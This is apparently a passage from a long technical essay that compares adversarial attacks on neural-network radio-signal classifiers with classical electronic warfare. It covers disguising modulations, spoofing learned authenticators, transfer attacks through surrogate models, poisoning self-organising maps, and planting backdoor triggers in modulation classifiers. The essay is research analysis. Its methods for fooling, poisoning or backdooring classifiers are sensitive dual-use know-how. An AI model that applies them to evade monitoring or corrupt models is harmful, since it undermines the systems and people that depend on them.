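To make its modulation look like a lower-order one, the sender encodes part of the information in how long each symbol lasts. For example, it could send 8PSK as QPSK by dividing the eight 8PSK symbols among three of the four QPSK points, in groups of three, three and two. A symbol's place in its group determines whether its point lasts one, two or three periods. The sender uses the fourth point when two consecutive symbols would otherwise use the same one. The average symbol lasts nearly two periods, which almost halves the data rate.

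The sender of our BPSK burst can use the same idea without any optimisation by sending random bits on Q, which turns the burst into genuine QPSK. In the benchmark suggested earlier, a cover transmitter sends those bits instead. Headquarters ignores Q, so the sender loses the half of its power spent there, or 3 dB, which is within the range that Flowers and colleagues found for a perturbation.

This method has drawbacks. Headquarters must work out the signal's phase from something other than the BPSK pattern, such as a known sequence at the start. A post that demodulates the burst as QPSK gets each real bit followed by a random one, so anyone who guesses the trick can discard the random bits.

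DelVecchio describes disguising the modulation by prior agreement as an existing alternative to adversarial attacks, but objects that the friendly receiver has to know the scheme and do more computing. The objection is reasonable when the receiver is cheap or cannot be changed. A perturbation needs no agreement with headquarters. Wang and Wang also have versions for senders with several antennas, in which the components add up to the original signal at the intended receiver, so the receiver does not have to change.

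### Lower power, narrow beams and spread spectrum

A listening post has to detect a burst and isolate it before it can label it. An adversarial perturbation affects only the label, whereas classical methods of hiding a transmission mostly act earlier. Transmitting at lower power, using a directional antenna or spreading the signal over a wider band can keep the post from noticing the burst.

Reducing power is the simplest method. In free space, halving it shortens the distance at which the post can receive the signal at a given strength by a factor of 1.4, but it also weakens the friendly link. A directional antenna avoids this. If it sends 20 dB less power towards the post than towards headquarters, the post must be at a tenth of headquarters' distance to receive an equally strong signal. However, the sender has to know roughly where headquarters is, and the post must not lie in the same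 direction.

Spread spectrum hides a signal by spreading its power over a wider band. With the 256-value pattern from the earlier example, the signal takes up 256 times the bandwidth, so the post receives 256 times as much noise with it. This lowers the post's SNR from 10 dB to −14 dB, while the correlator at headquarters recovers the loss.

The post can still detect such a signal if the transmission is long enough. At −14 dB the signal raises the measured power by 4%. Random variation in an average over 10,000 independent noise samples is about 1%, so the increase would stand out if the post knew the normal noise level accurately enough, which it often won't in a crowded band.

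These methods are better when the main danger is being located. A listening post that can take a bearing on a transmission can direct artillery at the sender, and misidentifying the signal does not make the bearing less accurate. These methods also require no knowledge of the enemy's software, so they are safer against an unfamiliar listener. Noise helps them against a distant listener, whereas it can undo an adversarial perturbation.

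An adversarial perturbation is more useful when the enemy is bound to detect the signal anyway, for example because the listener is close by or because the sender must use a fixed frequency, an existing radio and an unmodified receiver, with no spare bandwidth for spreading. It is also more useful when the listening post relies heavily on automatic sorting, so that nobody rechecks a signal the software has labelled uninteresting. Low-order modulations work best because they tolerate the disturbance.

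Even then the disguise can draw attention. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that labels a signal only if its best score passes a threshold. They set the threshold to reject a tenth of the ordinary signals the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly. They point out that a rejection lets the listener recognise that an adversary is transmitting and avoid trying to decode the signal with the wrong demodulator. A listening post with this classifier might flag the perturbed burst for an analyst, whereas an unperturbed one would have been logged with hundreds of others.

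### Passing for a known kind of signal

Disguise hides what a signal is, while imitation makes the receiver attribute it to another sender. The plainest peacetime example of imitation comes from shared frequency bands, where some radios may use a licensed band whenever the licence holder, called the primary user, is silent. In primary-user emulation, an attacker transmits a signal resembling the primary user's, and the other radios leave the band to the attacker. Flowers and colleagues cite a 2008 paper on defences against it, published well before neural networks became dominant in signal classification.

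How closely the attacker must imitate the licence holder's signal depends on the victim. A radio that only measures energy will give up the channel to any strong transmission. To fool a radio that checks the waveform, the attacker must send a faithful copy, which would also convince a human operator at a spectrum display. Imitative deception in war, where an intruder joins an enemy radio network, uses the same method but is harder, because the operators also judge call signs, procedure and what the intruder says.

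### Spoofing a learned authenticator

Some receivers use the physical properties of a signal to check who sent it. In *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020) simulated a receiver with a neural network trained to accept one transmitter and reject all others. Each decision used four QPSK symbols. The network could tell the transmitter apart from others because every device adds its own phase shift and every path has its own gain and phase.

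Their attacker has two radios, a transmitter and a helper receiver placed, ideally, near the victim. Together they train a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces imitations and the other tries to detect them. The steps are:

1. The attacking transmitter sends imitations, each with a flag that tells the helper it is an imitation.
2. The helper also records the real transmitter and trains its network to separate the two.
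3. The helper reports back, with one bit per signal, whether it took the imitation for the real thing.
4. The transmitter adjusts its own network to produce imitations that the helper is more likely to accept.

After training, the attacker needs only the transmitter. Random signals passed the victim's check 7.8% of the time. Recording the real transmitter and replaying it worked 36.2% of the time, because the replayed signal also includes the effects of the attacker's path. The trained network succeeded 76.2% of the time, and always when it transmitted from four antennas. The attacker also doesn't need to align its signal with another sender's, because it produces the whole transmission itself. All of these results come from simulation, except for a test in which small embedded computers generated the signals in under a millisecond.

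The three attacks would rank differently against a conventional receiver. It estimates the phase and strength of whatever arrives and corrects for them before decoding, so it discards the properties that exposed the attacker. The replay would be the most dangerous because it contains a real message, which a network without time stamps or message counters would accept. The training for the generated signal only requires a signal that the helper's classifier accepts, so it need not carry an order that an operator would obey.

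Replay has a classical precedent in meaconing, the rebroadcasting of an enemy's beacon. A generated signal has the same purpose, and training the imitation against a stand-in for the victim resembles a forger's practice. The target is unfamiliar, because it is a check on signal properties that no operator perceives.

### Counterfeit fingerprints

Radio fingerprinting identifies a particular transmitter, even among radios of the same model, by small flaws in its hardware. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the established uses of deep learning on radio signals. Long before deep learning, wartime interceptors recognised individual Morse operators by their "fist", the personal rhythm of their keying, and used it to follow units from place to place. To hide a unit's departure, a force could leave the unit's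 usual operator behind.

Restuccia and colleagues found, using five real radios, that replaying a recording did poorly against a learned fingerprint, while waveforms adjusted with feedback from the fingerprinting network did far better. A human operator is hardly a useful standard here, because nobody can see or hear the small hardware flaws that make up the fingerprint. A conventional receiver would have accepted all five attacking radios from the start, since it corrects most such flaws as ordinary distortion.

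Testing the attack on a second fingerprinting system would be more informative than the success rate, which is consistent with two explanations. The adjusted waveform may reproduce the original radio's flaws, in which case an analyst who measured those flaws with other equipment would also accept it, and the attack would be a forgery in the old sense, like imitating a Morse operator's rhythm. Or it may only contain a pattern that this one network associates with that radio, in which case other equipment would reject it. An attacker who wanted to fool a real enemy would need to know which explanation is right.

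### Choosing the wrong label

Targeted misclassification, the attempt to make a classifier report one particular wrong modulation, is the closest that adversarial perturbations come to imitation. A sender could use it to make its own traffic look like the enemy's, or to make a headquarters look like a minor outstation.

Making a classifier assign a signal a chosen wrong label generally takes a lot of power. DelVecchio describes tests that used a sign method with many small steps and direct access to the classifier's input. When the original signal was QPSK or AM-DSB, a form of amplitude modulation, the network gave most of the target labels a probability of 50% only when the perturbation was about as strong as the signal, a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of 0 dB. An attacker with the same access could replace the signal with an unrelated one of equal power using a perturbation at 3 dB.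 The tested method needed only about 3 dB less power than that, and DelVecchio doubts that a friendly receiver could still recover the message.

An attacker can more easily make a classifier mistake a signal for another modulation in the same family. When Flowers and colleagues perturbed a BPSK signal strongly enough to change its label, the network classified it as other modulations that use fixed points on the I and Q plane, not as frequency-shift keying or analogue speech. These easier changes are therefore the least likely to alter a listener's view of who is transmitting.

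An analyst who plotted a weakly perturbed burst would usually still see the original modulation, and a demodulator set for the false label would produce nonsense. Primary-user emulation and replay also fool the analyst, which links them to the older practice. A weak targeted perturbation has no close classical counterpart, because only one program classifies the signal as the other sender's. Its nearest relative is inverse gain jamming, which also produced a false result in only one kind of receiver.

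## What the attacker must know about the receiver

Simple range gate pull-off works on any radar that follows the strongest signal in its gate, so the jammer needs little beyond the radar's frequency and pulse timing. Because an adversarial perturbation computed for one classifier may hardly affect another, its sender has to learn something about the network in the particular listening post under attack, which transmits no signals for the sender to study.

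### How electronic warfare studies its targets

Armed forces begin with electronic reconnaissance, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2012 manual defines as detecting, locating, identifying and evaluating foreign electromagnetic radiation. Electronic intelligence, a branch of signals intelligence, is what analysts learn from radars and other devices that do not carry communications. It provides most of the information a radar jammer needs, because a radar reveals its frequency and pulse pattern whenever it transmits.

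Analysts collect the results in an electromagnetic order of battle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described this in 2020 as identifying the transmitters and receivers in an area, including inactive ones, and recording their locations, their signals and the units or platforms they support. Analysts might locate a silent listening post in some other way, but they would have no signals to record.

Captured equipment fills some of these gaps. In February 1942, British paratroops raided a Würzburg radar at Bruneval on the French coast and brought its main parts home, so engineers could examine the receiver as well as the pulses. In July 1944, a German night fighter landed in England by mistake, carrying a radar that the chaff then in use did not affect. Bomber Command was soon dropping chaff cut to a length that worked against it.

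The third method is electronic probing, which means deliberately sending radiation into an opponent's equipment to learn what it does and how well it works. For example, a force could send various challenges to an aircraft's identification transponder and note which ones it answers. The 2012 definition refers to "potential enemies", so probing can take place before a war. Probing works only if the target reacts in a way the prober can observe.

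### Modes held back for war

Forces usually protect against such study by keeping some ways of operating their sensors, radios, weapons and countermeasures in reserve. They seldom or never use these wartime reserve modes before a war or an emergency, because an enemy that knew about them in advance could exploit or neutralise them. For example, a radar might send pulses at regular intervals in peacetime and have an irregular pattern in reserve. When the radar switched to the irregular pattern, a jammer programmed from peacetime recordings would put its false echoes in the wrong places, at least at first.

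Reserve modes also work against a learned classifier. If the enemy has never intercepted a waveform, its training data probably contains no examples, and a classifier with a fixed list of labels will assign a wrong label. The sender may then not need a perturbation.

The classifier's owner has less reason to hide a model during peacetime than a radar's owner has to hide signals. Anyone within range can receive a radar's signals during ordinary use, but a listening post reveals nothing by radio. Keeping a model in reserve would mainly protect it against theft or capture.

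### From full knowledge to none

Research on adversarial machine learning also grades attackers by what they know, and most of the grades have some counterpart in electronic warfare.

| What the attacker has | How it helps | Nearest military source |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The attacker computes gradients on the target itself | A captured receiver with its software intact |
| Architecture | The attacker trains a network of the same design | Stolen documents or published research |
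| Training data | The attacker trains a stand-in on the same examples | Stolen signal recordings |
| Ability to query | The attacker sends inputs and observes the outputs | Electronic probing |
| None of these | The attacker guesses a design and gathers its own examples | Signals intelligence on other equipment |

Capturing a receiver gives the attacker close to full knowledge of it. The attacker learns its filters, its sampling rate and the number of samples in each input. Even if the attacker cannot extract the model's weights, it can test signals on the captured receiver in a laboratory as often as it likes.

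Querying works on a similar principle to probing. If the classifier returns a score for each label, the attacker can raise one of the 256 input numbers slightly, note how the scores change, and repeat this for the others. This takes 257 queries, including one for the original signal, and gives an estimate of the gradient without access to the weights. If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker usually needs more queries.

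A working listening post returns neither. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) distinguishes query-based attacks from transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes everything on another model and never queries the target. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), which concerns internet traffic, assumes an attacker with labelled public data but no access to the target's design, parameters or outputs. An enemy facing a silent post is in much the same position, except that public data may not resemble the data used to train the post's classifier.

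### Why a perturbation works on a second model

An attack transfers when a perturbation computed on one model, called the surrogate, also fools another. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024), a study of learned receivers that keep training while in use, attributes an attack's success partly to the target's own vulnerability and partly to the surrogate. A good surrogate has gradients that point in nearly the same direction as the target's, and a loss that varies little, so that the attack does not depend on the peculiarities of one model.

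The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a linear classifier, if the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of c with the target's, a perturbation computed on the surrogate has c times the effect of one computed on the target at equal power. It therefore needs 1/c² times the power to do the same damage. A cosine of 0.5 requires 6 dB more power. For a classifier with 256 inputs, random noise has a typical cosine of 1/16 with the target's gradient, so it requires 24 dB more power, as calculated earlier.

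In the linear case, an attack built on a surrogate can therefore beat noise by a wide margin even when the surrogate is far from perfect. Against a real network, the margin is smaller even with full knowledge of the target. Flowers and colleagues measured an 8 dB advantage over noise in that case, and a cosine of 0.4 would remove all of it.

### Surrogates for signal classifiers

In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson tested whether an attack computed on one network also works on another. They computed a universal perturbation (one fixed pattern for all signals) on a surrogate network and applied it to the target, VT-CNN2. VT-CNN2 slides small filters along the signal. The surrogate was fully connected, with every unit in a layer linked to every unit in the next, and had about three million weights. The perturbation did about as much damage as one computed on VT-CNN2 itself, even after random time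 shifts.

The attacker's network and the target's had different designs, but the attacker had the target's whole training dataset. Both networks also took 128 IQ samples as input, at the same sampling rate, and used the same eleven labels.

Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler at the University of Arizona varied the surrogate in smaller steps in *Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification* (2022). They attacked a recurrent network, which processes a signal as a sequence. It sorted windows of 512 IQ samples into Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They used the sign method throughout. The table gives the target's accuracy at two perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs). The PSRs are approximate because they come from a later paper by the same group.

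| Where the attacker computed the perturbation | Accuracy at about −14 dB | Accuracy at about −10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 28.7% | 10.8% |
| Same design, different random starting weights | 31.9% | 16.0% |
| First two layers with their sizes swapped | 49.8% | 21.4% |
| One layer fewer | 48.5% | 19.8% |
| A convolutional network instead of a recurrent one | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| Training signals with different noise | 47.0% | 33.2% |
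| None (Gaussian noise of equal power) | 91.4% | 90.5% |

Attacks built on every surrogate did far more damage than noise. The second row is relevant to captured equipment. If an enemy captures a radio and its owner retrains the same design on the same data, starting from new random weights, the owner gains only about five percentage points at −10 dB.

Attacks transferred worst at low power. At a PSR of about −24 dB, an attacker with full knowledge of the target cut its accuracy to 62%. Except for the surrogate that differed only in its starting weights, attacks built on the other surrogates left the target's accuracy between 83% and 86%, compared with 92% under noise. Knowledge of the target therefore matters most when the perturbation is small enough to be hard to notice.

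The attacker lacked the target's own data only in the row on training signals. Even there, attacker and defender received the same broadcast waveforms at the same SNR, and only the random noise differed. This difference alone doubled the target's accuracy under attack at −10 dB, from 16% to 33%. An army's recordings would differ from a public dataset in much more than noise.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) repeated the comparison with more attacks and targets in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*. The sign method reduced the recurrent network's accuracy to 12.8% when the attacker had full knowledge, 19.7% when the surrogate differed only in its starting weights, and 48.4% when the surrogate was convolutional. With a convolutional target, training the surrogate on signals with different noise had hardly more effect than changing its starting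 weights, so the doubling in the earlier experiment does not hold for every network.

The same study also tested DeepFool, an attack that moves step by step towards the nearest decision boundary and stops once the label changes, much like Sadeghi and Larsson's search. With full knowledge of the target, DeepFool beat the sign method, cutting accuracy to 8.1%. When the attacker did not know the target's layer sizes or design, it used more power than the sign method and did less damage. An attack that aims just past a boundary depends on knowing where that boundary is, so the attacks that need the least power also require the most accurate knowledge of the receiver.

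On the public modulation data, attacks on VT-CNN2 built from surrogates of nearly the same design worked almost as well as attacks built from VT-CNN2 itself. Attacks built from less similar surrogates worked noticeably worse, though still better than noise.

The surrogate and target in these experiments may have learned from almost the same short fragment of each protocol's signal. Zhang and colleagues at Arizona cut their protocol signals into windows with a step of one sample and had about 5,000 windows for each protocol. If each protocol's windows came from one continuous stretch, they covered only about 5,500 samples.

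### RAND's graded experiment

The clearest attempt to price each piece of knowledge used images instead of radio signals. Zhang and colleagues at RAND trained a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten categories. It was right 73% of the time on clean images. They then attacked it with the sign method at five levels of knowledge:

- With the network's exact weights, the attacker cut accuracy to 8%.
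- With its training data and architecture, but not its weights, the attacker cut accuracy to 10%.
- With the training data only, the attacker guessed 32 hidden layers instead of 64 and cut accuracy to 16%.
- With the architecture only, the attacker gathered its own data and cut accuracy to 15%.
- With neither, the attacker cut accuracy to 18%.

An attacker who knew nothing about the receiver thus lost ten points out of 65. When the researchers heavily blurred the images used to train this attacker's surrogate model, the target's accuracy rose only to 20%.

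That is a much smaller penalty than the Arizona group found between a recurrent and a convolutional network. One reason may be that both of RAND's networks were convolutional, so its wrong guess about the design was a milder mistake. RAND warned that results would vary from case to case and recommended that the US defence department run similar tests on its own models.

The RAND researchers also considered a defence that resembles a wartime reserve mode. The owner splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one. If an attacker appears to have stolen that model, the owner switches to another. The attacker then knows the architecture but not the new model's training data. In the graded experiment, an attacker with that level of knowledge still cut accuracy to 15%, so the switch might recover about seven points. But each model trains on less data,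 so it is weaker from the start. The researchers judged the defence generally more harmful than protective unless data is unlimited.

### Can the attacker tell that it worked?

A radar jammer can often detect its own effect. When pull-off breaks a radar's lock, the radar starts to search again, and the jamming aircraft's warning receiver picks up the change. Many jammers briefly stop transmitting to check. Operators on a jammed radio link may repeat themselves, increase their power or change frequency, and the jammer's crew can hear them do so.

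American doctrine treats such reactions as a source of intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest that degrading a system may be the best option when the purpose is to provoke the enemy and observe its response. They add that an attack can push an enemy towards systems that are easier to exploit.

When a listening post mislabels a sender's BPSK burst, the sender can't observe the error directly and has to infer it from what the enemy does later. Suppose the enemy jams one in ten of the bursts that its post labels correctly and one in fifty of those it mislabels. The chance that it jams none of 50 perturbed bursts is then 36% if the disguise works and 0.5% if it fails, a ratio of about 70. But the sender would have to know both rates, and the enemy might also have moved its jammer or switched off the post. The sender could check for this by mixing in some unperturbed bursts, though those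 would reveal the modulation it wanted to hide.

Some classifiers are easier to observe. A civilian radio that leaves a shared band when it recognises a licensed user reveals its decision by going quiet. A post that controls a jammer may also reveal something if the jammer chooses its waveform according to the label. Here the attacker can probe in the old sense, although each response may be slow and ambiguous.

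Long before neural networks, deceivers had to fool listeners who did not reply. In 1944, the Allies used false radio traffic, among other means, to simulate an army group in south-east England that threatened Calais. They could check whether Germany believed in it because they were reading German messages. An attacker who could read a listening post's reports would also get feedback on a perturbation, but obtaining those reports would take a separate intelligence success.

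### Stand-ins trained on other data

Without feedback, the attacker has to rely on laboratory tests of transfer, some of which are encouraging. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) studied radio links whose transmitter and receiver are trained together as one network. A perturbation computed for one receiver design worked on quite different designs without adjustment, and using several surrogates generally did at least as well as the alternatives. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) reports that basic attacks transfer only to a limited extent, while more elaborate ones transfer nearly 100% of the time against undefended models.

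A military sender also has an advantage that these experiments leave out. The post's classifier has to recognise the sender's own signals, so the enemy must have recorded or simulated them. The sender knows those signals better than the enemy does and can produce as many examples as it wants, but it still has to guess which other signals the classifier is trained to recognise.

The main argument against relying on transfer concerns training data. According to the 2024 study of distributed machine learning, most earlier work gave the surrogate the target's own training data. In radio research that is usually a public dataset, and networks trained on the same dataset can learn the same accidental features of it. A perturbation that exploits a flaw in RML2016.10a, such as the class that consists of noise, could transfer well between networks trained on that dataset but fail against a military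 classifier. The target receiver may also use a different sampling rate or input length from the surrogate.

The defender is uncertain as well. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* points out that the attacker could use any of an unlimited number of surrogate models and attack methods, so the defender has to treat the interference as an unknown attack.

A more useful test would train the surrogate and the target on separate recordings, made by different teams with different receivers, then measure how much more power the attacker needs. That extra power could decide whether a perturbation is worth using. Flowers and colleagues needed a PSR between −8 and −4 dB to hide BPSK with full knowledge of the network. If a poor surrogate added 8 dB to that, the perturbation would be at least as strong as the message. At that power, turning the burst into genuine QPSK would be the better disguise,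 because it requires no knowledge of the enemy's classifier.

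## What training adds to the points of attack

A learned classifier gets its rule from recorded signals, some of which may contain the enemy's own transmissions, so an enemy that cannot find out how the classifier works may still influence what it learns. A range gate lacks this weakness because its designer builds the rule into the circuit. Researchers described the weakness in radios about ten years before Sadeghi and Larsson published their adversarial perturbations.

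### Learning radios before deep learning

Clancy and Goergen (2008), in *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, pointed out that if a wireless device can learn from its environment, malicious elements of that environment can also teach it. Their subject was cognitive radios, which sense the spectrum around them and adjust their transmissions. *Security and Privacy Challenges in Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes an attacker who jams the radio whenever it tries a faster modulation. The jamming is ordinary, but a radio that bases its long-term behaviour on past experience may keep avoiding the faster modulation after the jammer has left.

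Khawar (2010), in *Spectrum Sensing Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, credits a 2009 paper by Newman and Clancy with extending this concern to signal classifiers. A classifier that updates itself with every new signal lets an attacker shift its answers gradually. Clancy and Khawar (2009), in *Security threats to signal classifiers using self-organizing maps*, worked out how to carry out such an attack.

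Their target was a radio in a shared band, which has to tell the licence holder (the primary user) from other users. It used a self-organising map, a small neural network that groups signals without labels. Designers had a good reason to let such a classifier keep learning. Clancy, Khawar and Newman (2011) explain in *Robust Signal Classification Using Unsupervised Learning* that noise, reflections and frequency errors change over time, and a classifier with fixed training cannot adapt to them.

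The map works as follows:

1. The receiver reduces each signal to a few features. Khawar used three: the standard deviation of the signal, of its average over ten samples, and of the differences between neighbouring samples.
2. Each unit of the map stores a value for every feature, and the unit whose values are closest to the new signal wins.
3. The winner moves part of the way towards the signal, and its neighbours on the map move a smaller part of the way.
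4. After many signals the units form clusters, and a separate program draws a boundary between the licence holder's cluster and the rest.

An attacker can move that boundary by choosing what to transmit. For example, three neighbouring units may have the values 0, 5.5 and 10 on one feature, where the unit at 0 stands for the licence holder and the unit at 10 for ordinary users. The middle unit is closer to 10, so it is grouped with ordinary users. The attacker then sends a signal with the value 3, which is closest to the middle unit. If the middle unit moves half of the way towards the signal and its neighbours move a quarter of the way, the units end up at 0.75, 4.25 and 8.25. The middle unit is now closer to the licence holder's unit and joins its group. Khawar derived the general conditions for such a step, which an attacker can repeat to move the boundary unit by unit.

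He then simulated three kinds of deceptive signal, which he called chaff, though they do not involve metal strips. Connection chaff lies on a line between the features of the licence holder and those of the attacker, cluster chaff lies all in one place, and random chaff lies anywhere. He ran each test 200 times with 600 genuine signals. In some tests the attacker's ordinary signal resembled those of other unlicensed users, and in others it was equally distant from theirs and from the licence holder's. He drew the boundaries with either K-means, which assigns units to the nearest of two group averages, or hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups until two remain. The table shows how often the classifier took the attacker for the licence holder.

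| Chaff | K-means, similar signals | K-means, equidistant | Hierarchical, similar signals | Hierarchical, equidistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35% | 0% | 42% |
| Connection | 0% | 36% | 0% | 75% |
| Cluster | 38% | 100% | 11% | 98% |
| Random | 0% | 58% | 39% | 55% |

The equidistant columns overstate the effect of the attacks, because the program had to sort three equally different kinds of signal into two groups and was wrong more than a third of the time without any attack. Under K-means, connection chaff did not raise that error rate. Cluster chaff worked best, probably because the distant lump of chaff formed one group and the remaining signals formed the second. In the K-means test, cluster chaff made the classifier mistake honest users for the licence holder as often as it mistook the attacker for the licence holder, which effectively disabled the classifier.

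Khawar's last simulation was closer to real use. The licence holder transmitted analogue FM, ordinary users BPSK and the attacker 16-QAM, at an SNR of about 10 dB. At first the strongest boundary separated FM from the two digital signals. The attacker then sent mixtures of the form δ × FM + (1 − δ) × 16-QAM, with δ chosen at random between 0 and 1. The map then grouped FM and 16-QAM into one class and left BPSK on its own.

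Once the map misclassifies its signal, the attacker could send ordinary 16-QAM and other radios would vacate the band. In primary-user emulation, by contrast, the attacker has to imitate the licence holder for as long as it wants the channel. Clancy and Khawar describe the misclassification as permanent, but that is true only if later genuine signals do not shift the map back.

The idea of corrupting a learned signal classifier over the air therefore dates from 2008 and 2009, and that classifier was already a neural network. Unlike today's classifiers, it worked on hand-designed features, and the attack used signals that anyone could notice. Flowers and colleagues acknowledged this research in 2019 but observed that the newer deep networks had been little studied with radio signals. The later research added small perturbations computed from trained weights.

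### False emissions and poisoned recordings

Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. A listening post's classifier is harder to poison than Khawar's map if its owner trains it once, at home, and then fixes its weights. Adesina and colleagues note that a radio attacker, unlike many attackers of image or text systems, cannot change the training data directly and can influence it only by transmitting.

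Whether those transmissions matter depends on where the data come from. According to Wong and colleagues, most research on learned radio classifiers uses simulated signals, because public software can generate and label them easily. An enemy's transmitter has no influence on a simulation. But Wong and colleagues also say that designers need recordings of real signals before fielding a system, because simulations can omit distortions that occur in practice. Some designers mix a small number of recordings into a large simulated set. The model then learns those distortions only from the recordings, and the enemy may have sent many of the recorded signals.

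Armed forces have faced a version of this problem with signal libraries. A radar warning receiver on an aircraft compares incoming pulses with a library that lists the ranges of frequency and pulse interval analysts expect from each known radar. Suppose a missile radar will use an interval of 900 microseconds in war, but in peacetime its crews vary the interval between 800 and 1,200 microseconds, and a civil radar nearby uses 1,000. If analysts widen the missile radar's entry to cover everything they recorded, it will also match the civil radar, and aircrews will get false warnings and may stop believing them. Connection chaff does much the same to a self-organising map by filling the gap between two kinds of signal.

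In both cases the opponent can collect only what the sender chooses to transmit, and the sender exploits this. The sender has to start long before it benefits, and it rarely learns whether it succeeded. Its crews also get less practice with the real settings when they train with false ones.

A library is easier to repair than a neural network, however. An analyst can read the entry for the missile radar, see which recordings support it and narrow the range. A neural network has no entry to read or correct, because each training example slightly changes weights that all the labels share. Poisoned examples can also do wider damage than a false library entry, which affects signals that match it. They may move the boundary between two labels for every transmitter, including those of third parties.

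Correct labels are an obstacle for the poisoner. If our side transmits BPSK and the enemy's analysts record it as BPSK, the recording does no obvious harm. Our side could still plant a misleading clue by having all its radios of one model add a faint steady tone in peacetime. If the enemy trains a classifier to recognise that model, the network may rely on the tone because it easily distinguishes the radio from others. When war comes, the radios drop the tone, and the classifier may fail to recognise them. Checking the labels in the training data would not have revealed the trick, because they were all correct. This would work less well against a general modulation classifier, because BPSK from other senders would not have the tone.

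An attacker can also use an ordinary jammer while the victim collects training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning*, combine traditional interference with data poisoning against networks that judge whether a channel is in use. For example, if an attacker transmits weakly during periods the victim records as empty, the network may learn to treat that signal as part of an empty channel.

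### A trigger planted in the training data

Poisoning of this kind makes a classifier less accurate overall, so its owner may notice poor results in testing. To create a backdoor, the attacker instead plants training examples that contain a small added pattern, called the trigger, and a wrong label. The trained model classifies ordinary signals normally but gives the wrong label when the trigger is present.

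Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, designed a trigger that a sender adds to its signal before transmission. They used OFDM, a method that divides data among many narrow frequencies, here 512. Each OFDM symbol was 640 samples long, including a repeated section that protects against reflections. Their attacker prepares the trigger in four steps:

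1. Divide each symbol into 10 or 20 windows and rotate each one to a common average phase.
2. Replace windows at random with windows from other signals, and measure how much each one changes a model's score for the wanted label. Choose the window that matters most on average.
3. Build the trigger from two ingredients: the typical content of that window in signals of the wanted class, and the direction in which those signals vary most.
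4. Add the trigger to that window in some of the training symbols and label them as the wanted class.

Within its window, the trigger is at least 15 dB weaker than the signal, which gives a PSR of about −25 dB or less averaged over a whole symbol. It disrupts communication between the sender and its friendly receiver far less than the perturbations that Flowers and colleagues used to hide BPSK, although the two experiments used different signals.

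Salmi and Bogucka simulated 100,000 examples covering eleven modulations, with fading and amplifier distortion. They compared their attack with two earlier ones that assumed full knowledge of the model and altered the data after reception. The table shows how often a convolutional network assigned the attacker's chosen label to signals with the trigger.

| SNR | Random-location attack | Input-agnostic attack | Salmi and Bogucka's attack |
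|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

When the signal was strong, the new attack did no better than the older ones, though the attacker needed to know less. It worked about as well on a recurrent and a fully connected network, and all three networks kept their accuracy on signals without the trigger. Three published tests for backdoors mostly failed to find it. One of them, which looks for unusual groups among the network's internal responses, detected the new attack in 8% of cases and the input-agnostic attack in 72%.

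The result at −16 dB is hard to explain as recognition of the trigger. At that SNR the trigger would be at least 31 dB weaker than the noise. A correlator that knew the trigger exactly would gain 18 dB over a 64-sample window and 11 dB more by combining all 14 symbols in a transmission, which still leaves the trigger below the noise. Perhaps the altered network gives the wanted label to most very noisy signals, with or without the trigger. Accuracy on clean signals would hardly reveal this, since any classifier does badly at −16 dB. The rate at which signals without the trigger received the wanted label would settle the question, but Salmi and Bogucka do not report it.

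They assume that the attacker has access to the training data but not the model, yet the second step requires a model's scores, so the attacker would have to train a stand-in. The "poisoning ratio" of about 4% refers to the 20 samples altered out of 512, not the share of training examples that the attacker corrupted, so a defender cannot use it to work out how many corrupted recordings the attack needs.

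Most importantly, the attacker changes the labels. A contractor who prepares the data can do this, as can anyone who tampers with a public dataset before an army downloads it, but a radio operator across the front line cannot. An enemy who can only transmit might add the trigger to genuine 16-QAM signals for years, so that the analysts' correct labels link the trigger to 16-QAM, and then add it to BPSK signals in war. This would work only if the network relied on the trigger more than on the modulation itself, and Salmi and Bogucka did not test whether it would.

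A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker plants during training, and classical electronic warfare has no close counterpart. Jammers exploit weaknesses that the receiver's designer left by accident. Identification transponders do respond to a secret signal, but their owners choose the signal. Sabotaged equipment is a better comparison. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. The machines seemed to their owners to encrypt messages normally, but the people who had rigged them could read the traffic.

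A radio backdoor combines that kind of sabotage with a wartime reserve mode. The saboteur needs access once, before the classifier goes into service. The trigger then stays off the air until it is needed, so listening posts cannot record it beforehand.

### Weaknesses that follow from a formula

Extra energy in one half of a range gate will move the gate. Its designer can work out this weak point on paper from the rule that steers the gate, and so can an opposing engineer.

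A classifier built on designed features allows the same kind of reasoning. One feature that separates modulations is a fourth-order cumulant. For a signal x with one sample per symbol and an average power of P, it is

C = (average of |x|⁴ − |average of x²|² − 2P²) / P²

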